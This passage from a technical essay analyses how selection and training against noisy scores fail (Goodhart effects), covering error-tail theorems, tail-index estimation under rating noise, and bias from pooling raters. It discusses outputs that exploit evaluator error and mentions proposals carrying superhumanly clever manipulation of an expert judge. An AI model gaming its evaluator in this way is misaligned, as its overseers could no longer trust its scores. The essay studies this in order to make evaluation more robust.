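| 10 | 0.00004% | 0.57 | 2.1 |
| 40 | Negligible | 0.89 | 8.0 |

With dependent error, mild selection works better than strict selection. At a threshold of t = 4, an output worth 3 scores exactly 3 and is rejected, although it is much better than the overrated mediocre outputs that pass. Because the best outputs are rated more accurately, they can no longer pass by being overrated, while mediocre outputs still can.

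Kwa and colleagues state that the average tends to zero in this example, but the limit is 1. The errors among the mediocre outputs are normal, so very high scores increasingly come from the best of those outputs. A score of t requires an error 2 points smaller from an output worth 1 than from an output worth −1, and at large t the smaller error is about e^(t/2) times as likely. The correction makes little practical difference, because the average is only 0.57 for scores that one output in two million exceeds, and it cannot exceed 1. With independent error, it could grow without limit.

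### The noisiest ratings win

In a smoother version of the example, the true value of the selected output does return to zero. Gui and colleagues consider a bounded V and a normal error whose standard deviation σ(v) varies continuously with true value. If σ(v) is largest at a single value v*, the true value of the selected output tends to v* as n grows. This limit is zero if the ratings are noisiest for outputs worth zero. If they are noisiest for bad outputs, the limit is below the average, so hard selection is worse than picking at random.

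The reason lies in the normal density. For an output of value v, the logarithm of the probability density of a score s is

−s²/(2σ²) + s·v/σ² − v²/(2σ²) − ln σ + constant, where σ = σ(v).

At high scores the s² term dominates, and v affects it only through the noise. True value enters in the next term, which grows only linearly in s. If output A is worth 0 and output B is worth 1, both with an error of standard deviation 1, a score of 10 is about 13,000 times as likely for B as for A. If output C is also worth 0 but has an error of standard deviation 2, a score of 10 is about 10^16 times as likely for C as for A. Gui and colleagues conclude that the best explanation of an extreme score is the heaviest error tail, then the widest spread, and only then the highest value.

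They tested this with true values spread evenly from −1.73 to 1.73 and an error whose standard deviation changed by a factor of 7.4 across that range. When the error grew with true value, the selected output's true value was still highest at n = 512 in all six settings. When the error shrank as true value rose, the selected output's true value clearly fell as n grew in four of the six. In the worst case it dropped by 1.94 from its peak, which made selection worse than a random choice. In one of those four settings, the evaluator still ranked pairs of outputs correctly about 83 percent of the time.

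Noise proportional to the size of the effect is a plausible special case. Suppose proposals range from wasting three months to saving two, and the error's standard deviation is a fixed fraction of the months wasted or saved. The ratings are noisiest for the proposals that would waste three months, so in the limit the evaluator selects one of those. If the best proposals would save four months, the evaluator selects one of them instead. The error has a light tail in both cases.

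### Scores that fail in new domains

In a model where the spread of errors varies, the errors are still random noise around the true value. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* welcomes the mathematics but rejects this assumption. The reviewer argues that a measure may approximate value well in the domain that inspired it but be unrelated or even opposed to value elsewhere. Smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world with more lifelike dummies than humans. Similarly, an expert may judge ordinary research proposals well but be helpless against one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The reviewer doesn't expect such failures to behave like independent noise.

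*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways in which relying too heavily on a metric becomes useless or harmful. In one, selection moves a system out of the region where the metric is accurate. A tail index estimated from ordinary outputs can't be used to predict this failure, because the relationship between score and value is different in the new region.

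A change of this kind may explain why true quality fell in earlier experiments with small reward models. That fall made Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true quality are dependent, perhaps because outputs with very high errors have features that people dislike. They also allow that a more powerful search might find heavy tails in the open reward models, or that the earlier models might have had heavy-tailed errors that the open ones lack.

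### What the tails still show without independence

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, which proves the theorems, also makes many of these criticisms. It lists independence and the treatment of optimisation as simple selection on a high score among the assumptions that real cases violate. It also concedes that error, X, may be an unnatural quantity to single out, because the world contains pairs of scores and values and X is only the difference between them. It advises developers only that they need a reason to believe that errors are light-tailed, that training differs from selection in an important way, or that the dependence works in their favour.

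Some conclusions about tails survive any form of dependence. Suppose output i has the highest score in a batch, and j is any other output. Since U_i ≥ U_j,

V_i = U_i − X_i ≥ U_j − X_i = V_j + X_j − X_i.

If no error in the batch exceeds M in either direction, the selected output is therefore worth at most 2M less than the best one. For normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 hour, there is about a 99 percent chance that none of 1,000 errors exceeds 4.4 hours, however the errors relate to value. If V is a power law with α = 2, the best of 1,000 outputs is typically worth 32 hours, so the selected one is worth at least about 23. With 10,000 outputs, the figures are 100 and about 90 hours. Selection is therefore safe when value is heavy-tailed and error is light-tailed, even if the two are not independent. In the counterexamples, V is bounded or normal, so errors can be as large as the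 differences in value.

Kwa and colleagues have other results that need no independence. They concern a developer who trains a model against its scores but limits its KL divergence from the original model, a measure of how different the two models' outputs are. Suppose the developer raises the total probability of outputs scoring above t to c/t. Each of these outputs scores at least t, so the average score rises by about c or more. The divergence is about

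(c/t) · ln[(c/t) / P(U > t)].

With c = 10 and t = 10,000, the divergence is about 0.01 if the scores follow a power law with α = 2, but about 10 if they are exponential with scale 1. As t grows, the power-law divergence falls to zero. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true value is light-tailed, a tiny divergence can barely change its average. So when scores are heavy-tailed and true value is light-tailed, a trained model can reach a very high average score with almost no gain in value, however error and value are related.

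Another response is to estimate tails separately for similar outputs. Independence is more plausible among short proofs, or among proposals on one topic, than in a mixture of all outputs. In the counterexample, choosing the highest score among 1,000 outputs gives an average true value of only about 0.4. If the evaluator could tell which outputs had error-free ratings, they could instead choose the best of those, typically worth 3.1. The groups in this example depend on V itself, which the evaluator can't see, so in practice they would need a visible sign of noisy ratings, such as claims that nobody has checked.

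Gui and colleagues recommend something similar for calibration curves. Averaging across prompts can produce a curve with several turning points, because selection may start to fail earlier on easy prompts than on hard ones. Looking at each group of prompts separately reveals the different patterns. But grouping doesn't help with a kind of output the evaluator has never seen.

### Only finitely many outputs

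A language model can produce only finitely many texts, so one of them has the highest score. As n grows without limit, best-of-n selection converges on that text (or on several, if they tie). The limiting true value is the true value of that text, so theorems about unbounded tails never strictly apply.

The objection is correct, but no evaluator comes close to that limit. The chat model would need about 10^582 draws to produce by chance the best text that Kwa and colleagues found by searching. A formula is useful to the extent that it describes the outputs in the range that n draws reach.

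Such a description stops working near a ceiling on value. Suppose hours saved follow a power law with α = 2 and a minimum of 1, except that no proposal can save more than 20 hours. One proposal in 100 then saves at least 8.9 hours, compared with 10 hours without the ceiling. One in 1,000 saves at least 17 hours instead of 32, and one in 10,000 saves at least 20 instead of 100. The power law is a reasonable guide at n = 100 but a poor one at n = 1,000. A ceiling of 10,000 hours would make almost no difference at either n.

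The tail index can matter at very small n too. Gui and colleagues estimate that with Student-t errors and a bounded V, selection begins to fail at about

n ≈ 1 / P(T > √α),

where T has a standard Student-t distribution with tail index α. This approximation requires the range of V to be small compared with the spread of the error. For α between 1 and 5, it comes close to the best values of n given earlier, all of which are below 25. A finite set of texts is easily large enough for a difference between these indices to affect selection.

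An evaluator with a finite pool of executed outputs can also calculate the result of selection without assuming any tail. Gui and colleagues use the probability that the output ranked j from the bottom wins when the evaluator draws n of K outputs without replacement:

C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(K, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose four proposals, listed from the lowest score to the highest, saved 2, 4, 12 and 1 hours. The average result is 4.75 hours for n = 1, 5.17 for n = 2, 3.75 for n = 3 and 1 for n = 4. For this pool, drawing two proposals is best, and the calculation requires neither a threshold nor a tail index.

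## How much rating noise and how few outputs a tail estimate can bear

A pool of checked outputs shows what selection achieves only up to the size of that pool. To predict the gain from a larger n, an evaluator must estimate the tail, usually from noisy ratings alone. If the errors have a lighter tail than true value, the noise does no harm at high enough thresholds. But a few hundred outputs do not reach very high thresholds, so the estimate depends on the size of the noise, the number of top scores, and the mix of prompts and raters in the sample.

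### What the theorems guarantee

Kim and Kokoszka (2020), in *Consistency of the Hill Estimator for Time Series Observed with Measurement Errors*, proved that noise does not change the limit of the Hill estimate if the errors are independent of true value and

P(|X| > t) / P(V > t) → 0 as t → ∞.

If each score is the sum of true value and an independent error, the scores' tail index α is that of the part with the heavier tail. The scores therefore have the same α as true value if value has the heavier tail, but if the error does, the estimate converges to the error's index. So this result helps only an evaluator who already has a reason to think that value has the heavier tail.

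The result also covers several kinds of dependent data. *Heavy Tail Analysis for Functional and Internet Anomaly Data* (Kim, 2021) reports simulations with 5,000 values and a true α of 2, in which dependence distorted the estimates more than noise did. When each value depended on the two before it, the estimates averaged 2.42 without noise and 2.47 with noise a fifth as large as the spread of the values. This matters for systems that produce new outputs by revising earlier ones.

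A correct limit does not guarantee a correct confidence interval. In their 2022 paper, Kim and Kokoszka add two conditions under which the usual 95 percent interval for 1/α remains valid in large samples. For an exact power law, the error's tail must fall faster than t^(−κ) for some κ above α + 1, and the number of top scores k must grow slowly enough that

√k / (n/k)^(1/α) → 0.

The denominator is the threshold that k of n outputs typically exceed. For α = 2, the number of top scores, k, must grow more slowly than √n, so quadrupling the number of outputs allows less than twice as many top scores. Kim and Kokoszka do not know whether the result holds without this limit.

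### Coverage in simulated samples

To find out how much noise real sample sizes can bear, Kim and Kokoszka simulated samples of 500 and 2,000 values with α = 2. They added normal, uniform, generalized Pareto or Student-t errors and counted how many of 1,000 nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true 1/α. Half of the simulations used an exact power law. The others used

P(V > t) = (t^(−2) + t^(−7)) / 2 for t ≥ 1,

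which is the distribution of a pool in which half the outputs have α = 2 and half have α = 7.

They chose k by four automatic methods. Hall's method uses resampling to minimise the estimated mean squared error. The KS method minimises the largest distance between the observed and fitted values, and the MAD method minimises the average distance. The Eye–Ball method imitates an analyst looking for a flat stretch of the Hill plot. The table gives the coverage in percent for 500 values with normal errors. The noise level is the standard deviation of the errors divided by that of the values.

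| True values | Method | No noise | 2% noise | 10% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact power law | Hall | 88.9 | 88.4 | 83.8 | 71.2 |
| Exact power law | MAD | 97.0 | 96.8 | 96.8 | 96.2 |
| Exact power law | KS | 83.4 | 84.0 | 77.2 | 67.6 |
| Exact power law | Eye–Ball | 95.3 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 90.5 |
| Mixture | Hall | 75.3 | 75.0 | 8.8 | 34.7 |
| Mixture | MAD | 18.7 | 18.5 | 7.5 | 70.8 |
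| Mixture | KS | 66.6 | 67.0 | 56.7 | 53.0 |
| Mixture | Eye–Ball | 93.6 | 93.4 | 92.6 | 77.8 |

The choice of method mattered more than moderate noise, and the type of error made little difference. The Eye–Ball method did well on both kinds of data because it used only about 51 top values, while MAD used about 220. MAD's coverage on the mixture rose at 30 percent noise, probably because it then used only about 90 values, though Kim and Kokoszka found the rise hard to explain in general.

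From these results they conclude that intervals are robust to noise of up to 2 percent. Human or AI ratings will rarely be that precise. If two independent ratings have the same error variance, their correlation is 1/(1 + ratio²), where the ratio is the spread of the errors divided by the spread of true value. Noise of 2 percent therefore corresponds to a correlation of 0.9996, and even 30 percent noise corresponds to 0.92. Raters whose scores correlate at 0.8 have errors half as large as the spread of true value, a higher noise level than any in the table.

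The guideline is cautious, however, since the Eye–Ball intervals were still reliable at 10 percent. The ratio also changes with sample size, because true value with α = 2 has infinite variance, so its sample standard deviation keeps growing with the sample while the error's does not. In Kim's samples of 5,000, errors about half as large as the spread of the values raised the average estimate of α only from 2.02 to 2.31. This shift is modest, but it could lead an analyst to conclude that the variance is finite.

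Large values of k are the main danger. With 2,000 values from an exact power law and 20 percent normal noise, coverage was about 90 percent at k = 200, 77 percent at k = 400 and 45 percent at k = 800. Without noise, it stayed near 95 percent at all three. Coverage sometimes recovers by accident as k grows. With 500 values, it was 71 percent at k = 150, 93 percent at k = 300 and zero at k = 400, probably because the estimate rises from too low to too high and passes through the right value in between.

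The methods can fail on real data even when noise is negligible. Kim and Kokoszka estimated tail indices for the times between traffic anomalies on 28 links of a US research network, with 247 to 603 observations per link. The times were accurate to five minutes, an error of less than 0.1 percent of their spread. On 8 of the 28 links, the four methods' intervals had no value in common. For the link with the most data, the Eye–Ball estimate of α was 1.38 and the KS estimate was 5.34, so one method implied infinite variance and the other a finite fifth moment. Danielsson, Ergun and colleagues (2019), who introduced the KS and MAD methods in *Tail index estimation*, also found that for daily share returns the choice of method changes the estimates enough to matter economically.

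### The distortion at a finite threshold

A short calculation shows how noise distorts the tail at a particular threshold. Suppose P(V > t) = t^(−α), and let X be an independent error that is small compared with t. The score exceeds t when V exceeds t − X, so

P(V + X > t) = E[(t − X)^(−α)] = t^(−α) · E[(1 − X/t)^(−α)].

Expanding the last term to second order gives

P(V + X > t) ≈ t^(−α) · [1 + αm/t + α(α + 1)s/(2t²)],

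where m is the mean error and s is the mean squared error.

A rater who is consistently generous by one point distorts the tail far more than one who is off by a point in a random direction. With α = 2 and t = 10, a mean error of 1 adds about 20 percent to the number of scores above the threshold. Noise with a mean of zero and a variance of 1 adds only about 3 percent, because overrated and underrated outputs partly cancel. At t = 5, the same two terms are 40 and 12 percent.

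Both distortions shrink as t rises, so the scores' tail falls more steeply than true value's and looks lighter than it is. Bachem, Ergun and de Vries (2021), in *Covariates Hiding in the Tails*, a Bank of Canada working paper, derive the effect of a constant shift on the Hill estimate. If every value is too high by m, the estimate of 1/α changes by about

−m / ((α + 1)u),

where u is the threshold. Their general formula for second-order terms gives the effect of zero-mean noise as −(α + 1)s / ((α + 2)u²).

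Suppose an evaluator uses the top 50 of 1,000 scores, with α = 2 and errors of variance 1. The threshold is then about 4.5. Zero-mean noise lowers the Hill estimate by about 0.04, roughly half its standard error of 0.07. A mean error of 1 lowers it by about 0.07, or about one standard error.

These formulas also explain why Kim and Kokoszka's theorem limits k. The standard error is 1/(α√k), so the bias from a mean error is negligible by comparison only if √k/u is small. Since u is about (n/k)^(1/α), this is the theorem's condition.

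The expansion fails when errors can be as large as t, so heavy-tailed errors require the sum approximation instead.

### How many top scores are enough

Even without rating noise, estimating a tail index requires many outputs because the estimate uses only the top few percent. If the top k = 50 outputs give an estimated α of 2, the 95 percent interval for 1/α is 0.5 ± 0.14, so the interval for α runs from about 1.6 to 2.8. The variance is finite only if α is above 2, so the evaluator could not tell whether it is finite.

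Suppose α is really 2 and the evaluator wants to rule out 3. The interval excludes 1/3 about half the time when

1.96 · 0.5/√k = 1/2 − 1/3,

which gives a k of about 35. If the top 5 percent of outputs follow the power law, that means 700 outputs. An 80 percent chance of success takes a k of about 60, or 1,200 outputs. Closer values need far more data: ruling out 2.5 instead of 3, again with even odds, takes about 96 top scores and 1,900 outputs.

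The number that matters for selection is often the difference between two indices. Catastrophic Goodhart requires the index of value to exceed that of error by more than 1. Suppose the indices are 4 and 2, and the evaluator knows both V and X for every output. If each index is estimated from k top values, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of about √(4² + 2²)/√k, or 4.5/√k. The evaluator would then need about 77 top values of each for an even chance of showing that the difference exceeds 1. If those values are the top 5 percent, the evaluator would have to learn the true value of about 1,500 outputs. At the $2,900 per idea that Si and colleagues paid, this would cost about $4.5 million.

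These figures assume exact power laws above the threshold. If the evaluator has to use the top 1 percent instead of the top 5 percent because of noise, each figure becomes five times as large.

### More outputs or more ratings of each

Rating each output several times and averaging the scores reduces independent noise, but slowly. The standard deviation of the error in the average falls with the square root of the number of ratings, so cutting it to a third takes nine ratings per output. An evaluator who can collect 9,000 ratings can rate 9,000 outputs once each or 1,000 outputs nine times each.

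Research on average scores mostly favours more outputs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divides a fixed number of model calls among test questions, prompt wordings and repeated calls. Differences between questions accounted for 80 percent of the variance, so its plan uses all the available questions before adding new wordings. Li and colleagues cite a similar result for some kinds of binary comparison, where labelling new items is better than relabelling old ones if the budget is large enough. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) considers the more general problem of giving some answers more judge calls than others.

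For a tail index, the answer depends on α. Let B be the total number of ratings, r the number per output, and σ² the variance of a single error with mean zero. Averaging reduces the mean squared error to σ²/r, but leaves only B/r outputs, which lowers the threshold that the top k exceed to (B/(kr))^(1/α). Substituting both into the bias formula shows that, for a fixed k, the bias is proportional to

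r^(2/α − 1).

When α is 2, the bias is the same however the evaluator divides the ratings among outputs. Giving each output nine ratings instead of one cuts the bias to a third when α is 4 but doubles it when α is 1.5, because with such a heavy tail, rating more outputs raises the threshold faster than averaging reduces the noise. The evaluator does not know α in advance, but a rough estimate is enough to choose between more outputs and more ratings per output.

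The calculation changes if the errors have a nonzero mean. Averaging does not reduce that mean, so only a higher threshold helps, and more outputs are always better.

When rating errors are heavy-tailed, the median of several ratings is a better summary than their average. In the far tail, the average of three ratings exceeds t mainly when one of the errors exceeds 3t. With a tail index of α = 2, this is about a third as likely as a single error above t, and the tail index stays at 2. The median exceeds t only if at least two of the errors do, which has a probability of about 3 · t^(−4). Taking the median therefore raises the error's tail index from 2 to 4, provided that the errors are independent.

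Evaluators can also concentrate their ratings on the outputs that determine the estimate. Suppose they rate 1,000 outputs once and then rate the top 200 nine more times, for a total of 2,800 ratings instead of the 9,000 needed to rate every output nine times. With α = 2 and normal errors of variance 1, the cutoff for the top 200 is a score of about 2.9, and an output worth 5 misses it only about 2 percent of the time. The final estimate should use only the nine later ratings, because outputs that barely make the cutoff tend to have positive errors in their first rating.

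### How many ratings the theory requires

In *Inference on Extreme Quantiles of Unobserved Individual Heterogeneity*, Morozov (2022) studies how precise each measurement must be when the sample is large. An analyst estimates a hidden quantity for each of N units, such as firms, from T observations per unit. The errors usually shrink like 1/√T. Unlike most of the results above, his theorem allows any dependence between the error and the hidden quantity.

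If the hidden quantity has no upper limit and the scaled errors have more than eight finite moments, the extremes of the estimates behave like the true extremes as long as N/T⁴ → 0. The fourth power arises because the largest of N such errors grows more slowly than N^(1/8) and averaging divides it by √T, so the largest error in the sample is at most of order (N/T⁴)^(1/8). For 1,000 outputs, T⁴ exceeds N once T reaches 6, and for 10,000 outputs the two are equal at T = 10. These rates are not guarantees, but they suggest that a moderate number of ratings can help a lot. With normal errors, N can grow almost exponentially with T.

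The theorem requires every error to vanish as T grows. More ratings from people who share a misconception do not meet that requirement.

Morozov also notes that the conditions can be stricter when the hidden quantity has an upper limit. Leipus, Philippe and colleagues (2019) study such a case in *Estimating long memory in panel random-coefficient AR(1) data*. Each time series has a hidden coefficient between 0 and 1, and they estimate how densely the coefficients cluster near 1. Their method needs the length of each series to grow much faster than the number of series. Their simulations use 750 series of 1,000 or 2,000 observations each, which is far more observations per series than the number of ratings any research proposal will get. The conditions are stricter because the distance to a limit shrinks until it is tiny compared with the noise, while a heavy-tailed value eventually far exceeds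 any fixed amount of noise.

Qi (2026), in *Shape without scale*, asks what an analyst can still learn near a limit if the noise never shrinks. His example is road safety, where researchers estimate the risk of crashes from near misses. The true severity is a time to collision, with zero meaning contact, and cameras measure it with errors that depend on the severity. Suppose the density of true severities near zero is proportional to s^a, and the share of measurements within h of the lowest possible reading for a given severity is proportional to h^(b+1). Then the share of all measurements within h of the lowest reading is proportional to

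h^(a + b + 2).

An analyst can therefore recover a, which describes the tail's shape, if they know b. Otherwise they learn only the sum, much as the exchange argument suggests.

The frequency of dangerous events remains unknown even then. Qi constructs two cases with identical distributions of measurements, in which the probability of a true severity below a fixed level differs by 78 percent. In one case the true severities are smaller and the instrument stretches them more. The same ambiguity arises when outputs have a maximum possible quality. Without calibration, an evaluator might learn from the scores how outputs become rarer as quality approaches that maximum, but not how many come within a given distance of it.

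### Pooling prompts and raters

Evaluators often pool ratings across prompts or raters to get enough top scores. This can bias the estimate even if every group has the same tail index. Bachem and colleagues show how this happens with US share returns, which shift together each month as the whole market rises or falls. Because the Hill estimate depends on where zero is, a rising market makes the upper tail look lighter and the lower tail look heavier.

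In monthly returns from 1963 to 2019, the estimated α of the upper tail had a correlation of 0.75 with the market's movement, and that of the lower tail −0.69. An analyst who ignored the shift would conclude that the risk of extreme returns kept changing, when much of the apparent change came from the market's level. According to the Bank of Canada's plain-language summary of *Covariates Hiding in the Tails*, the bias grows as more top values are used, because the additional ones are less extreme. The bias was small for the growth of county populations, which share few fluctuations.

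Raters who differ in leniency have a similar effect. Suppose one rater adds a point to every score, another subtracts one, and α is 2. The lenient rater supplies 4^(−2) / (4^(−2) + 6^(−2)), or 69 percent, of the scores above 5. The average shift is zero over all outputs but about +0.4 among scores above 5.

Bachem and colleagues propose two corrections. The first averages the estimates for the upper and lower tails, which have opposite biases. This also halves the variance, but it requires the two tails to be equally heavy. That is doubtful for research proposals, because a proposal can save far more time than it can waste. The second correction subtracts the average from every value. In simulations with 20,000 values, this removed nearly all of the bias from a constant shift and most of the bias when the shift differed between units.

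Subtracting the average works for share returns because the part not due to common factors averages about zero, but hours saved do not average zero. With α = 2 and a minimum of 1 hour, the mean is 2 hours, and subtracting it would create a new shift of −2 hours. A better method for ratings is to compare raters on outputs both have scored and subtract only the difference in their leniency.

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) fitted a model of rater behaviour to nine language models' ratings of hate speech and found that the language models differed systematically from human raters in both severity and use of the rating scale. If one rater's scores are all twice as large as another's and the tail index α is 2, the higher-scoring rater supplies four times as many scores above any high threshold. The index stays the same, but the top of the pooled sample then mostly reflects that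 rater's judgment and mistakes.

Pooling groups with different tail indices is a harder problem. In very large samples the heaviest tail dominates, but Bachem and colleagues show that in smaller ones the estimate is a weighted average of the groups' indices. Suppose one prompt in twenty produces values with α = 2 and the rest produce values with α = 4. With 1,000 outputs and k = 50, the Hill estimate averages about 0.30, which implies an α of 3.3 and is wrong for both groups. The α = 2 group supplies half of the values above a threshold only once the threshold reaches about 4.4, which roughly five of the 1,000 outputs exceed.
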